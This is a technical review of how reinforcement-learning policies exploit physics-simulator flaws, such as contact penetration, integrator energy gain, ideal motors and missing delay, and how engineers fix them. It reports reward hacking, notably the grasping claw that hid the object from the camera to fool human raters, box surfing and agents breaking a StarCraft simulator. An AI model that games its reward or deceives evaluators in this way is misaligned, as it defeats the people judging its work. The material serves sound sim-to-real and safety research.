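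In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, reinforcement learning agents learned to exploit contact physics in MuJoCo. Teams of simulated hiders and seekers moved boxes and ramps around a walled arena. The hiders built shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Some hiders then pushed the ramps through the arena's outer walls, where the seekers could not use them. Some seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

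The seekers also learned to climb onto a box, take hold of it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the agents had no legs and the simulation moved them by applying a force directly to their bodies, even when they stood on a box. A real robot on a box has to push against something outside the box to move both. Making the agents push off the surface beneath them would have removed the exploit, but even perfect contact forces, including friction, would not have. In the experiment, the hiders stopped the surfing by locking all the boxes in place before the seekers could reach them.

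*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the earlier collection on digital evolution, gathers 26 cases of surprising behavior by AI systems. It draws a related distinction between systems that satisfy their reward as literally specified and systems that break the intended limits of their environment. The same training can produce both. In a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, so they let the shields recharge and damaged them again. After the researchers patched this, the agents broke the simulator itself.

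In one robotics case, researchers trained a robot claw to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched short video clips. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The fault lay in the reward, since a real claw could do the same, though the behavior would be easy to mistake for a friction exploit. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

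### Measured differences between solvers

Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt several contact models in one program, with the same collision detection and robot dynamics, to compare them fairly. The results therefore describe the contact methods and not the finished engines, which add their own refinements.

The simplest test was a cube sliding across a plane, where theory gives the exact rate at which friction should remove energy. A solver for the full set of contact conditions matched the theory closely. RaiSim's model removed too little energy. The convex model that MuJoCo and Drake build on had a larger error, which grew in proportion to the time step, and it also made the cube bounce.

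The researchers then ran a walking controller on a simulated Solo-12. On flat ground with good grip (a friction coefficient of 0.9), the contact model barely affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground (0.3) with bumps of about 10 centimeters, the speeds under the convex model and RaiSim's model differed clearly from those under the full conditions. Even the solver for the full conditions sometimes reached its iteration limit on this terrain. Engines that give similar results for ordinary walking may therefore give different results for skidding, which a policy can try many times during training.

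This controller continually replanned its motion and had not learned from any of the simulators. The experiment therefore shows where a policy could find errors, but not how often training would exploit them.

In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) fitted six common models to recordings of real impacts. They found limits to how well any rigid-body model could perform on these data, and the best-fitting parameters were hard to interpret physically. A friction coefficient that reproduces one set of impacts may therefore compensate for some other error, and it can fail when a policy strikes the object differently.

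*CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested MuJoCo against a real robot arm that struck small blocks on a table. With its friction and damping tuned to real collisions, MuJoCo predicted the motion after impact to within 10% in 64% of tests for a half-cylinder, 50% for a square block and 49% for a triangular one. For the square block, it reproduced the loss of forward speed fairly well but not the loss of spin.

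He and colleagues also trained one policy in MuJoCo and another in a version whose collisions they had corrected with a small neural network. Each policy had to push the half-cylinder along three routes with repeated strikes. On the real table, the MuJoCo policy completed 7 of 30 attempts and the other policy completed 18. The corrected collisions probably helped, but some of the difference could be luck because there was only one policy per simulator. The result doesn't establish that the MuJoCo policy was exploiting the simulator.

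### Why threads and tight fits are hardest

A millimeter of overlap can determine whether an assembly task is possible, though it hardly matters under a walking robot's foot. *Factory*, by Narang, Storey and colleagues, gives a realistic clearance of about 0.1 millimeters for a 4-millimeter peg in its hole. An engine that tolerates a millimeter of overlap would let a policy push in a tilted or off-center peg that would jam in reality. Earlier studies of assembly in MuJoCo mostly avoided the problem by using clearances of 0.5 to 10 millimeters.

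Son, Yang and Lee warn in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Bolting Tasks with Tight Tolerance* that severe penetration lets a simulated nut pass through the bolt's thread without turning. If the reward depends on how far down the bolt the nut gets, the policy can learn to push the nut instead of turning it.

The usual ways of simplifying shapes make this worse. A convex hull, which encloses the part like a tight wrapping, fills in the grooves of the thread. Splitting the part into many convex pieces keeps the grooves but can create false edges that snag the nut. A detailed surface mesh of 10,000 to 50,000 triangles follows the thread closely, but checking every triangle against every other is slow. Triangles also have no thickness, so the engine may have difficulty pushing the nut back out once it has gone through the surface.

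*Factory* replaces these shapes with a signed distance function. Before the simulation starts, the software fills a three-dimensional grid around each part with distances to its surface, negative on the inside. The engine can then look up how deep any point lies and the direction out. For each triangle on a part's surface, the engine finds the point that comes closest to the other part or lies deepest inside it, because checking only the corners would let sharp parts cut into each other.

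For a small nut and bolt, this produces about 16,000 contacts, far too many to solve quickly. The engine groups neighboring contacts that push in nearly the same direction and keeps a few from each group, favoring the deepest. About 300 contacts are enough, because a smaller set of forces can produce the same net force and torque as the full set. This reduction makes projected Gauss-Seidel practical, with 16 iterations per step. A single GPU could then simulate more than 1,000 nut-and-bolt pairs in real time, whereas the previous best for a general-purpose simulator was one pair at one-twentieth of real-time speed.

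Good contact code also needs accurate models of the parts. Narang and colleagues found that publicly available models of a standard set of assembly parts often had the wrong clearances. The plug and socket of a network connector even overlapped when assembled. No solver can handle such a pair correctly, so the team redrew the parts to industrial tolerances.

They trained policies in simulation to pick up a nut, place it on a bolt and tighten it. They count successful training as evidence that their simulator is robust, because reinforcement learning tends to expose any weakness in a simulator. That evidence is weak on its own, since a policy that exploited flaws in the simulated thread would also have trained successfully. Their comparison of the simulated contact forces with published real-world values is more convincing, because a nut that slipped through the thread would be unlikely to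 produce realistic forces.

Son and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a nut's position and orientation whether it overlaps the bolt. When they checked only the nut's exact position and orientation, it still sank into the thread under random pushes. They then also checked 12 slightly shifted positions and orientations, so that some contacts would hold if others failed, and the nut barely penetrated. A policy trained in this simulator tightened a real 48-millimeter nut in 15 of 16 attempts, including 11 of 12 in which the bolt was 3 or 4 millimeters out of place. The trials were few, but a real nut can't pass through a steel thread without turning, so these successes could not have come from exploiting penetration.

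## Energy created by integration errors and solver instability

A physics engine can calculate every force correctly and still create energy, because it holds the forces constant during each time step while real forces keep changing. A real robot gets its energy from its battery, or from gravity as it moves downward. A simulated robot can also gain energy from these integration errors, and a policy can turn that energy into speed or height without extra work from the motors.

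### How a simulated spring gains energy

The simplest example is a weight of mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$. If $x$ is its distance from rest, its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, where $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$ is its angular frequency. Its energy per kilogram is

$$E = \tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac12\omega^2x^2$$

and in reality this never changes. For this spring, the textbook integration rule, known as explicit Euler, becomes

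$$v' = v - h\omega^2x, \qquad x' = x + hv$$

Putting these into the formula for energy gives

$$E' = \tfrac12(v - h\omega^2x)^2 + \tfrac12\omega^2(x + hv)^2 = \big(1 + (\omega h)^2\big)E$$

because the two terms containing $xv$ cancel. The energy therefore grows at every step, however short the step is.

If $\omega h = 0.1$, the energy gain is only 1% per step, but over 500 steps it compounds to a factor of $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. With a time step of 0.005 seconds, this corresponds to simulating a weight that swings about three times a second for 2.5 seconds. At a tenth of that frequency, the energy rises by only 5% over the same period, but at twice the frequency it grows by a factor of more than 300 million. An engine that looks accurate in ordinary motion can therefore still fail badly in fast motion.

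Semi-implicit Euler makes one change, which is to calculate the new position from the new velocity:

$$v' = v - h\omega^2x, \qquad x' = x + hv'$$

The following quantity then stays exactly constant:

$$\tfrac12v^2 + \tfrac12\omega^2x^2 - \tfrac12h\omega^2xv$$

Semi-implicit Euler keeps a spring's true energy bounded as long as $\omega h$ is below 2, where $\omega$ is the spring's natural frequency and $h$ is the time step. Above 2, the motion grows without limit. For a spring released from rest with $\omega h = 0.1$, the energy varies by about 5% in either direction, and the error does not build up. MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler because semi-implicit Euler is "strictly better". The DART engine also uses semi-implicit Euler, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

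A stable simulation can still be inaccurate. With $\omega h = 1.9$, the spring's energy can vary by a factor of up to 39 during the motion, and a body that breaks contact when the energy is high keeps the surplus.

Implicit Euler uses the force at the end of the step, so the engine has to solve an equation to find it. For a spring, this method divides the energy by $1 + (\omega h)^2$ at every step, so the motion dies away. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4) calculates the forces four times per step and combines the results. It also removes energy from a spring, but very little at moderate frequencies.

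| Integrator | Energy after 500 steps at $\omega h = 0.1$ | Stable for a frictionless spring |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | About 145 times the original | Never |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Within about 5% of the original | $\omega h < 2$ |
| Implicit Euler | About 0.7% of the original | Always |
| RK4 | Less than 0.001% lost | $\omega h$ below about 2.8 |

A policy can also benefit when the simulation loses energy. A robot arm that has to stop without overshooting is easier to control if the integrator damps its vibrations, but the real arm won't have that extra damping.

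### Dampers that add energy

A damper should only slow things down, but it can add energy if the time step is too long. Suppose a joint with inertia $m$ has damping $b$. If the engine calculates the damping force from the old velocity, the new velocity is

$$v' = \left(1 - \frac{hb}{m}\right)v$$

When $hb/m$ is 3, the velocity reverses and doubles at each step, so the energy quadruples. Light parts with strong damping are the most likely to become unstable. The damping may come from the joint's controller, whose constant $k_d$ has the same effect as $b$.

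Calculating the damping force from the new velocity solves the problem:

$$v' = \frac{v}{1 + hb/m}$$

The joint now keeps a quarter of its speed and never reverses. MuJoCo's implicit and implicitfast integrators treat most velocity-dependent forces this way, but not position-dependent forces, so they give the same result as semi-implicit Euler for the frictionless spring.

MuJoCo's developers found that RK4 was better than the simpler methods for systems that conserve energy, even when the simpler methods used time steps a quarter as long to match RK4's computation. In one of their examples, a complicated pendulum, the simulation quickly diverges under implicitfast, loses energy under implicit and conserves it well under RK4. But RK4 can be much less stable when large forces depend on velocity, so no single integrator is best for every robot.

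### Sims's twitching swimmers

Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited integration errors. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors in fast motion. Sims was breeding creatures to swim and scored them by speed. Some evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

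The spring calculation suggests that fast twitching worked because the error grows with the square of the frequency. Small parts could also twitch faster, because Sims made muscle strength proportional to a part's cross-section, while mass grew with volume. Halving a part's length, width and height left it with a quarter of the strength but only an eighth of the mass. The simulated water may also have added energy, in the same way as an overly strong damper. Its resistance depended on surface area and speed, so it was strongest, relative to mass, on small parts.

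Sims patched the exploit. The simulator he described in 1994 used an adaptive Runge-Kutta method, which estimates the error in each step and shortens the step when the error is too large. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. With this method, faster twitching mainly slows the simulation. The published swimmers paddled, wagged their tails or moved like water snakes.

MuJoCo's RK4 method uses a fixed time step, so it doesn't adapt in this way. It would handle a moderate twitch much better than explicit Euler, but a fast enough twitch would still exceed its stability limit.

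### A foot that lands between two steps

A better integrator doesn't prevent the engine from detecting a contact too late. Suppose a 1-kilogram foot moves down at 1 meter per second and is just above the floor at one collision check. After a time step of 0.005 seconds, it is 5 millimeters below the surface. The engine now treats the floor as an undamped spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per meter, and the energy in that spring is

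$$\tfrac12kd^2 = \tfrac12 \times 100{,}000 \times 0.005^2 = 1.25\ \text{joules}$$

The foot had only 0.5 joules of kinetic energy, enough to compress a real spring of this kind by about 3.2 millimeters. But the simulated floor didn't resist the foot on the way down, so it still has its 0.5 joules. The other 1.25 joules did not come from any motor. If the engine calculates the rest of the contact exactly, and gravity is ignored during it, the foot leaves the floor with all 1.75 joules:

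$$v_{\text{out}} = \sqrt{2 \times 1.75 / 1} \approx 1.9\ \text{m/s}$$

That is enough to rise about 18 centimeters. A perfectly elastic floor would return the foot at 1 meter per second, for a height of about 5 centimeters. In general, the exit speed in this worst case is

$$v_{\text{out}} = v\sqrt{1 + (\omega h)^2}$$

where $\omega$ again equals $\sqrt{k/m}$. Shortening the step to 0.001 seconds reduces the exit speed to about 1.05 meters per second.

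An engine would only approximate the foot's exit, and the result depends on its integrator. With the original 0.005-second step, the foot leaves at 1.5 meters per second under semi-implicit Euler. Under explicit Euler, it first sinks to 10 millimeters and then leaves at nearly 8 meters per second, with 60 times its original energy.

The gain also depends on when the foot reaches the floor during the step. If it lands halfway through, it sinks 2.5 millimeters and gains only a quarter as much energy. Training could favor movements that land just after a collision check, though random variation between episodes would make exact timing harder to learn.

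Damping the floor to fix this can fail in the same way as a joint damper. With enough damping to stop a permanently attached weight from oscillating (critical damping), and an exact calculation, the foot leaves at about 0.6 meters per second. If the engine instead calculates the damping force from the old velocity and keeps the 0.005-second step, the foot leaves at about 4.7 meters per second, much faster than with no damping.

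### Soft robots that shrank to get a longer time step

Soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and his colleagues gained energy by sinking into the floor in this way. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes in a ten-by-ten-by-ten grid. Some cubes expanded and contracted rhythmically like muscles, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. The score was the distance the robot's center of mass moved during ten cycles. Each evolutionary run had a population of 30 and lasted 1,000 generations.

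According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator estimated a safe time step from the number of cubes in a robot, with more cubes giving a shorter step. The robots evolved to have only a few cubes, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cubes could then sink into the floor before the engine detected a collision. The engine pushed the cubes back up with a force that added energy, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

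The simulator was VoxCAD. Its developers, Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, give a different rule for the time step:

$$h < \frac{1}{2\pi\,\omega_{\max}}, \qquad \omega_{\max} = \max\sqrt{\frac{k_b}{m_{\min}}}$$

Here $k_b$ is the stiffness of the connection between two neighboring cubes, and $m_{\min}$ is the mass of the lighter one. The maximum is taken over all connections in the robot. The time step does not depend directly on the number of cubes, although a smaller robot may have a longer step if it no longer contains the stiffest connections. Cheney's team may have used a modified rule, or the later account may have simplified it. Under either rule, the robot's body determined the time step, so evolution could make the physics less accurate by changing the body.

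The integrator was probably not the cause. Hiller and Lipson call their method "double Euler", but their equations update the position with the new momentum, which makes it semi-implicit. Their published rule also keeps $\omega h$ below about 0.16 for each connection. VoxCAD gives the floor the same stiffness as the cube touching it, so the formula for the foot predicts at most about 2.5% extra energy per landing for a single cube. A vibrating robot lands often enough for small gains to add up, but the fast drifting suggests that the actual time steps were longer than the published rule allows.

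Loss of friction helps explain how an upward push could move a robot sideways. VoxCAD applies Coulomb's law of friction, so when a bounce lifts a cube off the floor, the friction disappears and even a weak sideways push can move the cube.

The researchers increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size of the robots, and adjusted the time step calculation to reduce penetration. The larger minimum size blocked the particular bodies that had evolved, while the new calculation addressed the cause. The extra damping removed energy from each bounce, but it would also have affected robots that bounced legitimately.

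Cheney and colleagues list a gait called "Jitter", in which a long robot moves forward by bouncing its rear up and down. They also tested a version of the score that penalized every cube, so that a robot filling 400 of the 1,000 places kept only 60% of its score. Shrinking could therefore reduce the penalty as well as lengthen the time step, so a small, vibrating robot was not proof of an exploit.

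### Contact solvers that stop too early

Modern engines mostly avoid simple contact springs. According to MuJoCo's documentation, these springs ignore the other forces on a body, so each step leaves an error that the next step has to correct. A contact solver accounts for those forces, but it can also leave errors if it stops before converging.

Stopping early doesn't always create energy. With the contact impulses $\lambda$ and the same $G$ and $g$ as in MuJoCo's contact problem, the impulses change the robot's kinetic energy by

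$$\Delta E = \lambda^{T}g + \tfrac12\lambda^{T}G\lambda$$

For contacts without friction, bounce, softness or correction for overlap, the solver is designed to minimize this quantity. If projected Gauss-Seidel starts with all impulses at zero, each pass lowers the quantity or leaves it unchanged. Stopping early therefore leaves bodies moving into each other but cannot raise their kinetic energy. They gain energy later, when the engine pushes the overlapping bodies apart.

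To save time, many solvers start from the previous step's answer instead of zero. If a robot has just dropped a heavy object, the old impulses under its feet are too large, and a solver that stops early may leave part of the excess in place. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, the starting guess has no perceptible effect once the solver has converged. The effect becomes significant when users limit the solver's iterations or accuracy, as they sometimes do in MJX, a version of MuJoCo that can run on GPUs. Two simulated robots with the same position and speed can then receive different contact forces because their previous steps differed.

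Large mass ratios make early stopping more likely. Take a body of mass $M$ resting on a lighter one of mass $m$, which rests on the floor. Each pass of projected Gauss-Seidel multiplies the remaining error by

$$\frac{M}{M+m}$$

With equal masses, ten passes reduce the error to about 0.1% of its original size, but if the upper body is 100 times heavier, about 90% remains. The heavy body then sinks into the light one, and the overlap has to be corrected later. According to MuJoCo's documentation, ten passes are enough for typical robot models. MuJoCo's default solver uses a different method and usually converges in two or three iterations.

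Baumgarte correction can add energy when it pushes overlapping bodies apart, because the bodies keep their separation speed after the overlap is gone. A 50-kilogram robot pushed upward at 0.2 meters per second gains 1 joule of kinetic energy. A policy could gain height by repeatedly pressing the robot's feet into the floor. Some engines avoid adding kinetic energy by moving the bodies apart without changing their velocities, but lifting a robot this way still adds potential energy.

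The same problem can affect bounces. Engines often describe a bounce by the coefficient of restitution $e$, the ratio of the speed after impact to the speed before it. A ball with $e = 1$ should return to its original height. But if the engine detects the ball 5 millimeters below the floor, reverses its velocity and lifts it back to the surface, the ball bounces about 5 millimeters too high. For a ball that should rise 5 centimeters, that is about 10% more energy, enough to cancel the loss from a realistic coefficient of 0.95. With friction, the bounce rule itself can add energy if the surfaces reverse sliding direction during the impact.

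MuJoCo resets the simulation automatically when a number becomes invalid or too large. This stops a simulation that has blown up, but a 10% energy gain at each bounce may never trigger the reset. If the reset puts a falling robot back in its starting pose and the training code lets the episode continue, the policy could earn reward by making the simulation blow up.

### Spinning bodies in MuJoCo

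Energy errors still appear in current engines. A freely spinning body with an uneven shape, such as a thrown hammer, changes its axis of rotation. If the engine calculates this effect using the velocity from the previous time step, the body can gain energy until the simulation diverges.

MuJoCo's developers tried to fix this with midpoint integration, which uses the motion halfway through each step. According to MuJoCo's release notes, this method conserved kinetic energy to machine precision when no external torque acted on the body. However, it held external forces constant during each step, which added energy when the body was touching something. The developers restricted its use in version 3.8.1, released on May 11, 2026, and later replaced it with a method that also works during contact. With the new method, according to the release notes, spinning bodies no longer gain energy, but tumbling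 bodies gradually lose some.

These notes document energy errors in the original MuJoCo, but they do not show that a policy exploited them or that MuJoCo's GPU versions had the same errors. The fix also covers only single free bodies, such as a thrown tool. For a robot with moving limbs, the recommended implicitfast integrator still uses the old velocity to calculate the forces caused by rotation. MuJoCo's documentation defends this choice because such forces change rapidly only at high rotation speeds, which are uncommon. But if spinning a limb quickly earns more reward, training can make those speeds common, as happened with the fast twitching of Sims's swimmers.

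## Ideal motors, missing delay and bang-bang control

Even with accurate contacts and a good integrator, a simulator can give a policy energy that real motors couldn't supply if it models the motors as ideal, delivering any requested torque instantly and at any speed. A policy trained on such motors can learn to kick harder, reverse faster and correct its balance sooner than the real robot can.

### Torque, speed and battery voltage

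An electric motor's torque depends on the current through its windings. A turning motor also acts as a generator, and the voltage it generates, called back-EMF, opposes the supply. The faster the motor turns, the less voltage remains to drive current, so the available torque falls. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, start from the equations of an ideal direct-current motor, which combine to

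$$\tau = K_t\,\frac{V - K_t\,\dot q}{R}$$

where $V$ is the applied voltage, $R$ the resistance of the windings, $\dot q$ the motor's speed and $K_t$ a constant that relates torque to current. At full voltage, torque therefore falls along a straight line as speed rises.

Take a motor that produces 30 newton-meters (Nm) at standstill and nothing at 30 radians per second. At 20 radians per second, it can produce

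$$30 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{20}{30}\right) = 10\ \text{Nm}$$

At 20 rad/s, an ideal simulated motor still produces 30 Nm. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so the ideal motor delivers 600 watts, while the real one delivers 200. The real motor's power peaks at 225 watts, at half its top speed, but the ideal motor's power keeps growing with speed. Rewarding a policy for running fast therefore encourages it to use power that the real motor can't supply.

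The straight line also shifts down as the battery drains. Tan and colleagues allowed for a battery voltage between 14.0 and 16.8 volts. If the example motor produces 30 Nm at standstill at 16.8 volts, it produces 25 Nm at 14.0 volts, a sixth less. At 20 radians per second, the same voltage drop halves its torque from 10 Nm to 5 Nm.

Motor electronics also cap the current, and the battery limits total power. Twelve motors drawing 200 watts each need 2,400 watts. A robot limited to 1,500 watts cannot run them all at once at that power, even though each motor is within its own limit.

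### What the gearbox adds

Most legged robots use gears to trade motor speed for torque. Gears lose some torque to friction and have a small gap between their teeth, called backlash. When the motor reverses, it turns freely across this gap before it pushes the leg the other way. Half a degree of backlash in a knee lets a foot 30 centimeters away move about 2.6 millimeters without resistance from the motor.

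The gears also multiply the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor. *Booster Lab* (2026), which describes a training system for the Booster T1 humanoid, gives the inertia felt at the joint as

$$J_{\text{arm}} = N^2 J_m$$

where $J_m$ is the rotor's inertia and $N$ the gear ratio. The ratio counts twice because the rotor turns $N$ times as fast as the joint and the gears then multiply its resistance by $N$ again. Simulators call this added inertia armature. A rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 10:1 gearbox adds 0.01 kg·m², while a uniform half-kilogram shank 30 centimeters long has only 0.015 kg·m² about the knee. If the simulator omits the rotor, the same torque accelerates the shank about 67% faster than it should.

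### Twenty milliseconds of delay

On a real robot, the sensors need time to measure, the computer to run the policy, and the messages to reach the motors. Suppose this takes 20 milliseconds in total. A motion that repeats five times a second has a period of 200 milliseconds, so the response is late by

$$\frac{20}{200}\times 360^\circ = 36^\circ$$

of the cycle. This matters because a late correction can push in the direction the joint is already moving. For a joint under proportional-derivative control that oscillates at angular frequency $\omega$, with a delay $T$ in the whole feedback loop, the effective damping is

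$$b_{\text{eff}} = k_d\cos(\omega T) - \frac{k_p}{\omega}\sin(\omega T)$$

Delay weakens the damping term and makes the spring-like term feed energy into the motion. With a stiffness $k_p$ of 60 Nm per radian and a damping $k_d$ of 1.5 Nm·s per radian, effective damping at 5 cycles per second is 1.5 without delay but only 0.09 with a delay of 20 milliseconds. At 25 milliseconds it is −0.29, so the controller drives the oscillation instead of damping it. A simulator that omits the delay keeps the full 1.5, so this loss of damping never appears in training.

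Robots avoid much of this by running the joint controller on a fast chip near the motor. On Minitaur, a small four-legged robot without gearboxes, Tan and colleagues measured a delay of 3 milliseconds in that inner loop and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds in the loop through the policy. At 3 milliseconds, the effective damping in the example is still 1.31. Delay affects the policy's own reactions more, and a policy that balances by reacting instantly in simulation earns reward that it would lose on hardware.

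### Why training drifts to the extremes

Trained policies often command full effort one way, then full effort the other, with little in between. Engineers call this bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a result from optimal control theory.

They consider a command $a$ between −1 and 1 that affects the robot's motion linearly, and a reward that depends on the robot's state, minus a cost $c(a)$ for using the command. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at each moment is the one that maximizes

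$$\sigma a - c(a)$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much future reward a little more command would bring. If commands cost nothing, this is a straight line in $a$, and a straight line has its highest point at one end. The best command is then 1 whenever $\sigma$ is positive and −1 whenever it is negative. Even if $\sigma$ is only 0.01, so that extra effort hardly helps, full effort is still optimal.

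Adding a penalty on the command $a$ changes which command is best. With a penalty of $|a|$, the best command is zero until $|\sigma|$ exceeds 1, and then it jumps to full effort. With a penalty of $a^2$, the best command is $\sigma/2$, up to the limits, so a $\sigma$ of 0.01 now calls for a command of 0.005. The theory assumes continuous time and no randomness, whereas reinforcement learning works in discrete steps with random exploration, so Seyde and colleagues also tested the idea experimentally.

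They used tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated benchmarks that includes walking, running and balancing a pole on a cart. Policies usually choose commands from a Gaussian distribution, which covers the whole range. The researchers replaced this distribution with a choice between the two extremes for each joint, and trained both kinds of policy with four learning algorithms. The restricted policies generally performed as well as the ordinary ones. They did worse on some pole-balancing tasks, notably those that penalized commands, because they could not apply a small force to hold the pole still. With one algorithm, which learned from images, they also did badly at spinning an object with a finger.

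The ordinary policies could use the whole range of commands but still mostly chose the extremes, especially for the finger, the two-legged walker and the four-legged robot. To check that the restriction to two values wasn't merely helping the policies explore, Seyde and colleagues also trained two-value policies to copy trained Gaussian ones. The copies worked well on every task except humanoid walking, so the original policies' skill depended little on intermediate commands.

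Bang-bang control can be optimal even under perfect physics if the reward ignores effort, in which case the problem is the reward and not the simulator. It becomes a simulator exploit when the simulated motor follows reversals that the real one cannot. Penalties on effort and abrupt commands can discourage it, but in Seyde and colleagues' experiments, they also lowered the four-legged robot's score on the original task. In the experiments where rewards were rare, the penalties led ordinary policies to save effort instead of exploring.

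### Why real drives cannot follow

The current in a motor cannot jump, because the windings have inductance. Bao and colleagues write its rate of change as

$$\dot i = \frac{1}{L}\left(v - R\,i - k_e\,\omega_m\right)$$

where $L$ is the inductance, $v$ the applied voltage and $k_e\omega_m$ the back-EMF. The motor therefore smooths its commands, passing slow changes and weakening fast ones. Bao and colleagues warn that training without this effect often produces policies that are too aggressive or badly timed, and that become unstable on the robot.

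If a policy switches its torque command between 30 and −30 Nm every 20 milliseconds, and the drive responds with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the actual torque peaks at about 23 Nm, just before each reversal. The average torque over a cycle is zero, but the current heats the windings the whole time. In a geared joint, each reversal also drives the teeth across the backlash into the other side, which causes wear and adds a jolt that the simulated joint lacks.

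Seyde and colleagues tested their policies with delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings, and with a lower control rate. The bang-bang policies lost no more performance than the Gaussian ones, probably because the robot's own inertia smoothed the motion. But the tests took place in simulation, where gears don't wear and windings don't burn out, so they provide little evidence about hardware.

### Capping torque by speed

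The most direct remedy is to limit the simulated torque according to the joint's speed. At each time step, the simulator calculates the requested torque, looks up the most the motor can produce at its current speed, and applies the smaller of the two. *Booster Lab* measured the torque-speed curve of each type of motor on the robot and set fixed torque and speed limits at the curve's bend, or knee point. For the robot's knee joint, these were 60 Nm and 12.57 radians per second. Fixed limits are simple and keep the policy within the measured curve, but they rule out fast, low-torque movements that the real motor could make.

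A torque limit that falls with speed allows these movements. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows full torque up to a cutoff speed, then lowers the limit to zero at the motor's top speed. Both speeds come from the manufacturer's specifications. The team set a lower top speed when training the robot to turn itself in mid-air, because legs that push against nothing can move dangerously fast. *OmniXtreme* (2026), which trains humanoids for acrobatics, also lowers the torque limit as speed rises, and then subtracts friction losses.

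Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, found that even the straight line is too generous near top speed. The electronics of a modern brushless motor apply voltage in two perpendicular components, and only one of them drives the current that produces torque. Simple models set the other to zero. When the motor turns under load, however, that component grows with both speed and torque, and the two must share the battery's voltage:

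$$v_d^2 + v_q^2 \le V_{\max}^2$$

Here $v_q$ is the component that drives torque and $v_d$ is the other. If $v_d$ takes 60% of the maximum, only 80% remains for $v_q$. Tao and colleagues calculated the torque limit from this condition. They also used measurements from their own motors to correct for magnetic saturation, which reduces the torque a motor produces per unit of current at high currents.

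They trained policies for BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram four-legged robot, and compared their top speeds in MuJoCo. The policy trained with the refined model reached 12.4 meters per second, the one trained with the straight-line model reached 11.7, and the one trained with a limit that allowed full torque at all speeds up to the maximum reached 11.0. This last policy was slowest because it had learned to rely on torque that the test did not provide, so it lost power and its body pitched back and forth.

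The MuJoCo test presumably used the refined limits, which would favor the policy trained on them. The motor model also accounted for only part of the improvement. Tao and colleagues kept each new speed command within 1 meter per second of the robot's current speed during training, and removing this rule also cut the top speed to 11.0 meters per second. The real robot reached 13.2 meters per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors. These runs used the full method, so they confirm that it works on hardware but don't measure how much the motor model contributed.

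### Adding delay and inertia

A simulator can model delay by storing recent sensor readings and giving the policy an old one, or by holding back each command before applying it. Tan and colleagues delayed the sensor readings. They measured the delay by sending Minitaur's motor a brief pulse and timing how long the resulting movement took to appear in the sensor readings. If no stored reading was exactly the right age, the simulator interpolated between the two nearest.

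Tan and colleagues' experiments on the real robot are an early test of whether motor models and delay matter. The 2024 survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* counts the work among the first successful transfers of walking from simulation to a four-legged robot. The researchers trained trotting policies under three simulation setups. The first was the original simulator, without delay or a realistic motor model. The second added random pushes to make the policies more robust. The third had the pushes, the delay and a better motor model. For each setup, they trained 100 policies, chose the three with the highest simulated return, and ran each three times on Minitaur.

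All the chosen policies did well in simulation. On the robot, the policies from the first two groups performed poorly, while those from the last group earned about as much reward as in simulation. Random pushes alone therefore did not make up for the missing motor physics. Tan and colleagues report that the delay and the motor model were both necessary, since policies trained without one or the other failed on the robot. The test was also demanding because choosing the top three of 100 by simulated return favored any policy that had benefited from simulator errors.

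The motor model had to include saturation as well as back-EMF. With back-EMF alone, controllers that worked in simulation often made the real Minitaur sink to the ground or left it unable to lift its feet. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) reproduced the effect in simulation. Under a policy meant to be robust but trained with a linear relation between current and torque, the simulated robot tended to sink when tested with the more accurate relation. Searching for a suitable strategy in the more accurate simulation could also fix this, without correcting the training model. On a real robot, such a search would need trials on the hardware.

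Rotor inertia is easier to add, since most engines accept an armature value for each joint. It removes the extra acceleration a policy would get from weightless rotors. It also reduces the risk that strong damping on a light joint adds energy, although an armature value larger than the real one makes the simulated robot too sluggish. Backlash is harder to include, because the engine has to track the motor and the joint separately and detect when the gear teeth meet. Without it, a policy can reverse the simulated joints more cleanly than the real robot can.

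### Command filters and softer joints

A command filter smooths the policy's output before it reaches the motor. A common version mixes each new command $a_t$ with the previous filtered command:

$$u_t = \alpha\,a_t + (1-\alpha)\,u_{t-1}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the policy switches between 1 and −1 at every step, the filtered command only swings between about 0.11 and −0.11. Rapid switching then has almost no effect, so training no longer favors it. The policy can still hold each extreme for many steps, so the filter doesn't prevent slow bang-bang control.

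The filter also affects movements the robot needs. At 50 commands per second, it cuts a 5 Hz motion to about a third of its size and delays it by 53 degrees. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the motion keeps three quarters of its size and the delay falls to 26 degrees, but rapid switching gets through at a third of full strength. Engineers should use the same filter in training and on the robot, because adding it only on the robot introduces a delay that the policy has never experienced.

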